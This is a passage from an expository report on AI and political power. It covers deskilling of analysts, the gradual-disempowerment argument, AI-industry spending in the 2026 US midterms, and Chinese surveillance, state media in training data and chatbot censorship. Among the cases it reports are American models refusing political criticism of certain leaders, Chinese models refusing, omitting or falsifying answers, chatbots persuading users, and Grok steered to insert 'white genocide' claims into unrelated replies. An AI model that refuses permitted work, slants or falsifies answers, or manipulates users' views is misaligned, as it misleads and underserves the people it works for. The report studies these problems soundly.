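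The analysts' problem differs from the one with the platform and the model, where neither department wants to go back once both have changed, so they only need to agree on a date. The analysts would be tempted to stop checking even after all of them had agreed to do it, so they need a rule that someone keeps enforcing. Hila therefore recommends institutional norms and better communication.

The dilemma is harder to escape if people get worse at checking without practice. Suppose the analysts are so out of practice that the effort of checking a report is 12. Even if everyone checked, each would get a benefit of only 10, so a rule requiring checks, which would have helped in the first year, would now make them all worse off until they retrain. They may also not notice that their skills have declined. In Hila's model, errors make users trust AI less and change their habits, but someone who has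 stopped checking sees fewer of the errors. The model is theoretical, and measuring this loop in a real office would require planting errors and recording who finds them.

Hila does not think such a situation is permanent. A serious mistake could make many people start checking at once, particularly if each is watching what the others do. This would work much better if it happened while some of them still knew how to check.

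### Would institutions still need people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. People who are needed can strike, resign or refuse. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would lose some of its reasons to keep ordinary people educated, healthy or content. This could happen without any AI system seeking power. The paper also predicts that these changes would reinforce one another, for example when companies that need fewer workers use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them.

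Critics object that people would still have votes and property. In many countries, retired people have plenty of political influence without working. If AI systems did what their users asked, people could also use them to notice what was happening and organise against it. These are good reasons to doubt that the process is inevitable, but retired people vote in countries that still need most other adults to work. States funded by oil revenue are perhaps the nearest comparison, since they need less tax from their citizens. Many are undemocratic, though scholars disagree about how far oil is the cause. No government yet runs with few enough people to test the argument directly.

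The dispute over Claude involved a small version of the same problem. An intelligence analyst can refuse to carry out an order they think is wrong. When a model does the analysis, part of that check may pass to the company that trained it. Michael objected to a supplier whose policy preference was "baked into the model", and his objection was reasonable because voters can remove a government but not a company's management. However, changing suppliers doesn't bring back the analysts who could have refused an order.

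## The 2026 US midterms: turning AI wealth into political influence

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what a government can demand of an AI company. AI companies and their investors also want things from the government, and in 2026 they spent heavily on the congressional elections. Pierson's account of power suggests how such spending could pay for itself:

1. AI makes some companies and investors rich.
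2. They spend part of the money on politics.
3. Politicians adopt or keep the rules these donors want.
4. The rules make AI more profitable, so the donors have more to spend.

The first two links are easy to document. Much of the money came from personal fortunes, and the sums are small for the donors. Anthropic gave $40 million to a political group in 2026, about five hours of its third-quarter revenue. The evidence for the third link is mixed, and there is hardly any for the fourth.

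### Why losing power may lead to more spending

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson modelled a loop of this kind in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008). They distinguish formal power, which comes from laws and constitutions, from informal power, which comes from money, organisation or force. In their model a small elite and a much larger group of citizens compete to set economic rules. The elite gets its way when

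φS > ω + η

where S is what the elite spends on informal power, φ is the influence each dollar buys, ω is the citizens' own informal strength, which varies unpredictably, and η is the advantage that democracy gives them.

Suppose the elite spends $100 million and stops there because another dollar would bring less than a dollar in expected gains. A reform then raises η by an amount that takes $50 million to offset. At $150 million, the elite has the same odds of winning and the same return on another dollar as it had at $100 million before the reform, so it stops there. The reform costs the elite $50 million but doesn't change who is likely to set the rules. This exact offset depends on the model's simplest assumptions, and under others the extra spending makes up for only part of the loss.

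The midterms changed who holds formal power but not the rules that grant it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democrats' new majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The model predicts that AI companies will now spend more to influence Democrats, and there are early signs of this. Nvidia has sought out Democratic lobbyists, though it also faces congressional hearings. Leading the Future, a large network of pro-industry donors, plans to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

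But in the model, more spending always buys more influence. If voters resent the donors and turn against their candidates, φ can fall below zero, and the elite then has no reason to spend more, at least openly.

### Two networks with opposite aims

Most of the money went through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future began in August 2025 and supports light AI regulation, with a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First started a few months later to oppose it and supports stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans.

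The donor information in the table comes from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and Scripps News (2026). The spending figures and results come from a syndicated report on NDTV Profit, published within days of the election.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic |
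| Funds, as announced or reported | $140 million | $80 million |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Supported candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The Leading the Future network said in April that it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By 14 October, its main committee had reported receipts of only $76 million in its filings, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). Pledges and the network's nonprofit arm, which doesn't have to name its donors, may explain some of the difference.

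Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million, and the Brockmans together gave about $25 million. If all of this went to the main committee, three households supplied nearly all its money. Such concentration helps an industry organise, since three households don't need to persuade hundreds of others to pay their share. It also makes the network fragile, as when Brockman backed out of a second $25 million gift after many OpenAI employees objected.

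Anthropic gave its money to a nonprofit tied to Public First, on condition that nobody spend it on elections. The gift may still support campaigns indirectly, because paying for a group's other work can free other donors' money for campaigns.

The two networks' spending totals $117 million, but Stan cites a figure of $79 million for AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The larger figure probably includes issue advertising, running costs and state elections. Both figures are far below the $471 million that President Trump's super PAC spent, according to Political Wire's *Trump’s Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026).

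### What the win rates measure

Candidates backed by Leading the Future won about 85% of their races, mainly because the group chose candidates who were likely to win anyway. A group that supports 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 30% chance would see about 42 of the 48 win even if its money had no effect.

In Oklahoma, for example, the network supported Kevin Hern, the Trump-endorsed front-runner for a Republican Senate nomination (Fox News, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future had by then spent $7.4 million on the general election, 31% of it on competitive seats (HR NEWS, 2026). It spent over $500,000 on each of two Republicans in such seats, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North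 Carolina, and both lost.

Public First's rate may be lower because it chose harder races or supported weaker candidates, so the lower rate doesn't show that its money did less. Measuring the effect of either network's money would require comparing its candidates with similar ones who didn't receive any.

### Manhattan and South Carolina

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of advanced AI. Leading the Future made him its first target and spent about $8 million against him. Public First spent $13–15 million to support him, depending on the count. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by about four points.

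Bores's supporters had less money than his opponents if the count includes a super PAC with money from Michael Bloomberg, New York's former mayor, which spent $10 million on Lasher. Without that super PAC, the side that spent less seems to have won. Lasher also had endorsements from the governor and from the retiring congressman. An early poll makes it even harder to credit the attack ads with Lasher's win. In March, after nearly $2 million of those ads, Bores led Lasher 20% to 19%, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. That poll came from Public First's side, but it suggests that the race was close before most of the money arrived.

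The result did little for Leading the Future's policy aims, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who also wrote state AI laws, won House seats with Public First's help.

In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), though earlier counts were lower. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

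About half of the money came from a new committee, Building the Future. It reported no income through the end of September, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), so voters could not learn from that report who was paying for its advertising.

The $4.8 million wasn't enough to save Graham's seat, even in a strongly Republican state. Her defeat doesn't show that the money hurt her, since the donors stepped in during the final weeks, when her seat already looked doubtful and Democrats were winning across the country.

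### Votes, access and deterrence

Leading the Future said it expected its money to do more in primaries than in general elections, and research on campaigning suggests why it might. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that calls, visits and advertising have no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. They found larger effects in primaries, where party labels can't guide voters.

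Donors may care more about how politicians vote than about who wins. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. Three quarters of the estimates showed either no statistically significant effect or an effect opposite to what donors would want. However, these studies covered small, legally limited contributions made before super PACs existed.

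The 2026 candidates showed little sign that donors had bought their loyalty. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertising for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, but he supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's largest beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

Access is better documented. In an experiment Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings, telling some that the attendees were local constituents and others that they were local donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often for donors, though this doesn't show that donors changed how anyone voted. Access of this kind would explain why a network spends money on candidates who don't need it, since they will be in office and may remember who helped.

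A donor can also gain influence through threats. In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan model a group that can either support a politician or fund her opponent. If she believes the group will otherwise fund her opponent, she does what it wants, and the group never has to spend the money. Campaign spending may then understate the group's influence, and the best evidence of that influence would be bills that legislators were afraid to introduce.

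The crypto industry is the most successful recent example. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $40 million in 2024 to defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator and critic of the industry, who lost his seat. The next year Congress passed, with votes from both parties, the first major federal law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens that track the value of a currency. Trump wanted the law too, so nobody can say how much Fairshake contributed to its passage. Citation Needed, White's project, describes Leading the Future as an explicit copy of Fairshake that shares one of its strategists.

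The threat is weaker for AI than for crypto. A politician who supports crypto regulation gains few votes to offset an expensive attack, because most voters don't care about the issue. But by late 2026 most voters were worried about AI, and Public First had shown in Manhattan that it would match an attack with its own money. Even in crypto the method has limits. Fairshake spent $166 million in 2026, and Ohio still elected Brown to the Senate again.

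### A backlash against data centres

Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres, including an outright ban on building them in Ohio, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). These results are the clearest evidence of public opposition, because voters were deciding directly on construction.

The effect on candidates is harder to establish. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in an NBC exit poll said data centres were crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. But people are poor judges of why they voted, and other concerns, such as the economy, ranked higher. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed having a new data centre near them but voted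 mainly for Republican candidates.

A Talking Points Memo article reports on an August survey of 1,000 adults. Opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. Opposition to data centres may have led people to support Democrats, or people already leaning towards the Democrats may have adopted the party's view.

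Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records as AI "boosters". That figure means little without the share of boosters among the House Republicans who won. If that share was also 13 in 15, boosters lost at the same rate as other House Republicans.

Even so, politicians behaved as if the issue mattered. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced a halt to new data-centre permits. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who has vowed to impose a moratorium on construction. Democrats who took the governorships of Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had also campaigned against data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

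The build-out provoked opposition, candidates took it up, and the winners can now restrict construction. This might be the start of a reactive sequence, but whether it continues depends on what the winners do in office. Congress may prefer to protect electricity customers without stopping construction. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would do this and also change the federal permit process, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

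### Influence outside elections

Leading the Future's main aim is federal pre-emption, a national law that overrides state AI laws. Congress has so far refused to pass one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in November Republicans tried to revive the idea (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

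Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. Colorado, which had passed a broad AI law in 2024, replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. This sequence of events, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), is perhaps the best evidence for the loop's third link, although the pressure came from lawsuits and the White House rather than campaign advertising. Connecticut, by contrast, adopted a broad AI law in 2026 even though a trade association asked the governor to veto it.

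In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Leading the Future supported Obernolte in his primary. The draft became the FRONTIER Act. After the midterms, Trahan instead proposed a federal minimum that would leave stricter state laws in force. Obernolte has not yet agreed.

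Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them. This makes it much easier to block a federal safety law than to pass one, so the access that Leading the Future has bought may still be useful. But pre-empting state laws also requires a new federal law, so the states can keep regulating while Congress is deadlocked.

Nvidia's lobbying shows that a company can win a favorable rule without profiting from it. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, built a close relationship with Trump and lobbied for months for permission to sell advanced H200 chips in China. The administration agreed in December 2025, and by May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None of those chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted H200 shipments. In November, Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, who had resigned over a scandal. Lau and colleagues report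 that his return added momentum to a push in Congress for tighter export controls. The third link held for a while, but the fourth never produced the expected sales.

Personal access can also prevent a rule. In May 2026 Trump postponed an order that would have increased federal oversight of AI, after what Fox News called "apparent pushback from AI leaders". Appointments can provide more permanent access, since an adviser who already shares investors' outlook doesn't need a donation to hear their case. Trump chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist, to advise him on AI and cryptocurrency from the start of his term.

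On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company can abandon its promises once they become hard to keep. Companies could also cite the accord to argue against binding rules. But no public evidence links it to campaign spending, and the companies that signed it disagree about regulation.

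### Whom would the rules protect?

AI money was spent on both sides of the Manhattan primary, so "the AI industry" isn't a single elite like the one in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. When two networks spend against each other, much of the effect may cancel out. But both networks promote AI and disagree about the conditions for developing it, so a politician who wants to stop development can expect little help from either.

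Anthropic's support for stricter rules could also benefit its business. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year. That would be 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 40% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million.

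Europe's data protection law had an effect of this kind. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15% after the law took effect. Concentration among those suppliers rose by 17%, because websites were more likely to drop small ones. The law may still have given people privacy that was worth the loss of competition.

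The FRONTIER Act would limit this problem by covering only developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). DeepSeek's V3 needed about a thirtieth of that, so a small company could build a model that large without meeting the bill's requirements. It would have to meet them if it used far more computing to try to catch up with the leaders, which is when a fixed cost might discourage it most.

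Opponents of state regulation also claim to defend small companies. Matt Schruers, head of the trade association CCIA, argues that conflicting state laws are especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He may well be right about laws that cover every business using AI. The argument is weaker for laws that cover only the largest developers, which can afford lawyers in every state.

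Whom a rule will help therefore depends less on a company's motives than on which companies have to comply and what the public gets in return. Trahan's planned changes to the FRONTIER Act would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Anthropic and its closest rivals would probably bear most of the compliance costs, because they are furthest along in automating their own research.

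## China: facial recognition, state media and censored chatbots

Unlike the politicians US political donors have to work through, China's Communist Party can't be voted out, but it still has to contain unrest and keep enough people willing to obey. AI could help with both. Police can use facial recognition to find protesters, and chatbots can repeat the government's account of events to people who never read a state newspaper. Each use could reinforce itself, because police contracts may pay for better surveillance software and what chatbots write may become training data for later ones.

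### Buying facial recognition after unrest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined several sets of records to test the surveillance loop. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news articles. Among nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, they found 28,023 between security agencies, mainly the police, and facial-recognition companies. They also collected the software that 7,837 such companies had registered with the government.

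The researchers followed each prefecture, a unit of local government, over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, or 18 incidents, the prefecture's security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. That was roughly 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests the police were reacting to it.

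A local slump might still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked for unrest that depended on the weather. On a day when protests break out in several places, thunder or rain helps determine which cities have protests, and police purchases don't affect the weather. An algorithm picked the best predictors from 18 weather measures and their combinations. When the researchers used only the unrest that these predicted, the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. Bad weather can also hurt the local economy, but controlling for local income and tax revenue changed the estimate little.

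Security agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying facial recognition, they hired fewer police, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. A government that needs fewer officers on the street depends less on their willingness to act against their neighbours.

### Did the purchases reduce unrest?

Police buy facial recognition where they expect unrest, so places with more of it may also have more protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that usually brings unrest, and tested whether it had less effect where security agencies had already bought more of the technology. A one-standard-deviation increase in the technology reduced the effect by about a quarter. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect governments that like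 new technology.

The evidence for this step is the weakest in the study. The reduction is statistically significant at the 5% level in only two of the four reported versions. It is also a reduction in how strongly unrest responds to the weather, not in the amount of unrest. In average weather, the same estimates imply at most about 0.15 fewer incidents a quarter, from a mean of 2.4. The true reduction may be larger, since places with more unrest buy more of the technology. Censorship could also hide some incidents, though the researchers found similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of event and argue that the authorities seldom suppress news of local unrest.

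The evidence that suppliers benefited is stronger. Two years after its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half of the additional products were for commercial customers. The contracts bring in money and give companies access to police data, which can help them develop other products. Companies with such contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies that won other government contracts in similarly troubled places. But the number of products is a rough measure of innovation, and Beraja and colleagues describe the products as mostly small inventions.

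Part of this loop limits itself. If unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition, and the purchases reduce unrest, the police have less reason to buy more. The loop grows stronger only if the extra software makes later surveillance cheaper or more effective, which the study doesn't test.

The study also can't show that facial recognition keeps the Communist Party in power. The party ruled throughout the period, and reducing local incidents is very different from preventing a revolution. Beraja and colleagues say they don't attribute China's stability mainly to AI. In November 2022, people in several closely watched cities protested against pandemic restrictions, and the government lifted most of them within weeks. Surveillance may help the police find protesters afterwards even when it doesn't stop a crowd from forming.

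### State media in training data

The information loop depends on legitimation, the belief that an arrangement is right. The government controls what newspapers print, and developers train models on that text. Chatbots then repeat the official framing to users, who may adopt it and repeat it in new texts. Developers then train models on those texts too.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the early steps. The researchers collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese authorities had scripted or distributed through an official study app. They searched for long passages from these articles in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. More than 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, which is only 1.64% of the Chinese documents in the collection but about 41 times the number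 from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the matching share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so developers couldn't remove most of this material by excluding official websites.

Smaller languages can be more exposed to state media because they have less other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which assembles 118 million state-media articles, finds that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

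Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested what models had memorised. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of distinctive phrases from state media, and the models correctly completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. Newer models complete considerably more.

To test the effect of scripted articles, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an older open-weight model that had seen little Chinese. After training on 6,400 of them, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on similar events had a weaker effect. The original model answered that China was an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China was a democratic country. The experiment shows that scripted text can slant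 a model's answers, but the effect may be larger in a small model trained on a high concentration of such text than in a commercial model trained on a far larger mixture.

To test commercial models, the researchers compared their answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions on other subjects. In a larger test with an AI judge, the figure ranged from 69% for Claude Sonnet to 88% for Claude Opus. Questions from real users produced similar results. These percentages don't measure how much more favourable the Chinese answers were, so a slightly warmer answer counts as much as one that repeats official slogans.

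Waight and colleagues found that the pattern extends beyond China in a study of 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to give more favourable answers about the country in its own language than in English. This is only a correlation, and countries with less press freedom differ from others in many other ways.

Nobody has measured whether AI-written text increases the share of official framing in later training data. Repetition alone would not increase it. Suppose 20% of what people write about a political topic follows the official line, and AI writes half of all new text. If models follow that line as often as their training data does, the share stays at 20%. If they follow it 1.2 times as often, the share rises with each generation of models and settles at 25%. Official framing therefore reinforces itself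 only if models exaggerate the slant in their data, and developers can train models to reduce that slant.

### Refusals, omissions and false answers

China also regulates chatbots directly. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that, for example, harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment and register their services before offering them to the public. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

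In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025. Many were about people and events the government had censored. Each model received every question 100 times. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese.

| Model | Refused to answer | Completely inaccurate answers |
|---|---|---|
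| BaiChuan (China) | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 10% | 8% |
| Five American models | 0–3% | 6–10% |

A user who gets a refusal knows that an answer is missing and can look elsewhere, but omissions are harder to notice. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model replied that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, without mentioning the system that blocks foreign websites. Other answers were false, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Pan and Xu count serious omissions and inventions together as completely inaccurate, so their figures don't show which is more common. Some of these answers are probably ordinary mistakes, since American models make them too.

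Chatbots may refuse fewer requests without becoming less censored. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes such a shift in Chinese models that interpret images. With fewer refusals, users would have fewer signs that anything was missing.

Pan and Xu's study is observational, but its comparisons together make deliberate restriction the most likely reason Chinese models refuse more often than American ones. If training data were the reason, a model should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu did find more refusals in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology can't explain most of the gap. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was released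 before the rules took effect, though one early model is weak evidence.

State media in training data therefore seem mainly to affect the tone of a model's answers, whichever country it comes from, while Chinese rules affect whether a Chinese model answers at all. These influences overlap because Chinese regulators also act on training data. After a campaign in 2025, China's internet regulator reported that BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources". Such a change could leave later models with less of the information they would otherwise refuse to discuss.

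American models sometimes apply other countries' speech restrictions without being ordered to. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports a test by Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions. Researchers in Australia asked ten American and Chinese models to write political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests concerning five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those concerning five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for political material, so developers can evidently avoid this behaviour.

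### Do chatbots change people's minds?

Experiments show that chatbots can change political opinions, though in the largest experiments researchers had told the chatbots to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. The most persuasive combination of training and instructions moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. When people talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

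Opinions about well-known candidates can be harder to move. Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots before several elections in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025). In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

People may also adopt views from software that only helps them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media was good for society. Some had an AI assistant that suggested text favouring one side. Those who got suggestions favouring social media were about twice as likely to argue for it as people without an assistant, and their later survey answers shifted the same way. Sterling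 Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar shifts among about 2,600 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Most participants didn't notice the bias, and warning them about it didn't remove the effect. Both studies measured opinions soon after the writing task, so they don't show how long the change lasts.

Regular use of a chatbot could maintain an effect that would otherwise fade. If a conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40% of the change survives each month, less than one point is left after three months. If the person had a new conversation every month and each one had the full effect, the total would level off at nearly 17 points. In practice, later conversations would probably add less, and ordinary answers with a mild slant should persuade less than a chatbot built to argue. No experiment has yet followed people through months of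 everyday use of a chatbot that learned its slant from state media.

### From opinion to legitimacy

Even a lasting change of opinion may not make a government more legitimate. Ferrara (2022), in *The Development of Political Institutions*, recalls Machiavelli's warning that people are easy to persuade but "it is difficult to fix them in that persuasion". Machiavelli concluded that rulers need force for when people stop believing. Legitimacy matters most in a recession or after an unpopular order, when people have reason to disobey. To show that chatbots had strengthened legitimacy, researchers would need evidence that users still accepted the government's right to rule at such times.

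In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Davide Cantoni and colleagues studied new school textbooks that China introduced in different provinces at different times. Students who had used them later trusted officials more and considered China more democratic. State-written text can therefore change beliefs for years, but these students had studied it for exams, which is far more exposure than reading a few chatbot answers.

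Haifeng Huang's *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) found that Chinese students exposed to more political education were no more satisfied with the government, but they thought it was stronger and were less willing to join protests. Such propaganda can help a regime by discouraging resistance, even if people don't believe the message. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a protest might have a similar effect by reminding users that the government is in control.

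Surveys can't easily distinguish belief from fear. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), by Erin Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, found that over 90% of respondents expressed support for the party when asked directly, but only between 50% and 70% did when the survey method hid individual answers. If researchers asked Chinese chatbot users directly whether they supported the government, they could mistake cautious answers for evidence that the chatbots had persuaded people.

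### Political pressure on chatbots elsewhere

Companies and elected governments also try to influence what chatbots say about politics. Waight and colleagues cite xAI's admission that a change to Grok's software had steered the chatbot towards a particular political topic. In May 2025, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and xAI said the change was unauthorised. The researchers also mention Google, which suspended Gemini's ability to make pictures of people after users complained about historically inaccurate images.

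India's government objected in 2024 when Gemini said that some experts had described Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies as fascist. The technology ministry then told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable models, but following criticism it dropped this requirement within two weeks. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts after the chatbot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The same month, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A developer that wants government customers might meet such a condition by changing its model for everyone, particularly if a separate version is expensive to maintain.

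Organizations can also influence models through training data without censorship. Waight and colleagues found signs that public-health agencies affect what models say about vaccine schedules, because the agencies publish a lot of consistent text. This kind of influence can be useful when the text is accurate.

The mechanism can therefore operate in democracies too, but it is probably stronger in autocracies. American chatbots have several owners with different politics, and users who dislike one can switch, so competition can reduce a bias that one company introduces. China also has many developers, but competition among them does little to reduce a bias that they must all adopt. They answer to the same regulator, and the government began blocking ChatGPT in 2023.

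### What works against the loops

Open-weight models offer a way around Chinese rules. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. But most people use chatbots through a website or an app instead of running a model themselves, and a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public still has to register it. Retraining a model to stop refusing also may not remove a slant the model learned from millions of documents.

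Access to uncensored information may have little effect if people don't look for it. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free software for reaching blocked websites. Nearly half never used it, and access alone had little effect on what students knew or believed. The researchers also rewarded some students for reading foreign news for a few months. Those students kept reading it after the rewards ended and became more critical of the government. Like the Google users who came to prefer Bing, they wanted the alternative only after trying it.

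People can also discount information from an official source. In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), Huang found that crude propaganda lowered Chinese students' opinion of the government, although it also made them less willing to protest. Discounting is harder with a chatbot, because its answer doesn't show that a phrase came from a government script. If users learned that chatbots repeat official language, they might distrust chatbots too.

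A government that represses dissent can misjudge how much opposition it faces. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), Timur Kuran argued that many East Europeans had hidden their opposition to communism until the protests of 1989 revealed how many others shared it. The regimes had looked stable partly because people were afraid to say what they thought. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts make a similar argument about AI in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023). Where people censor themselves, a model has few examples of open dissent to learn from and becomes worse at recognising it, so more repression can make the data less useful for controlling people.

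A government that can read users' conversations with chatbots might recover some of this information, because people ask chatbots questions they would never post in public. But once users suspect that officials are reading, they have reason to censor their questions too.

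## YouTube's Content ID: automated enforcement and room for change

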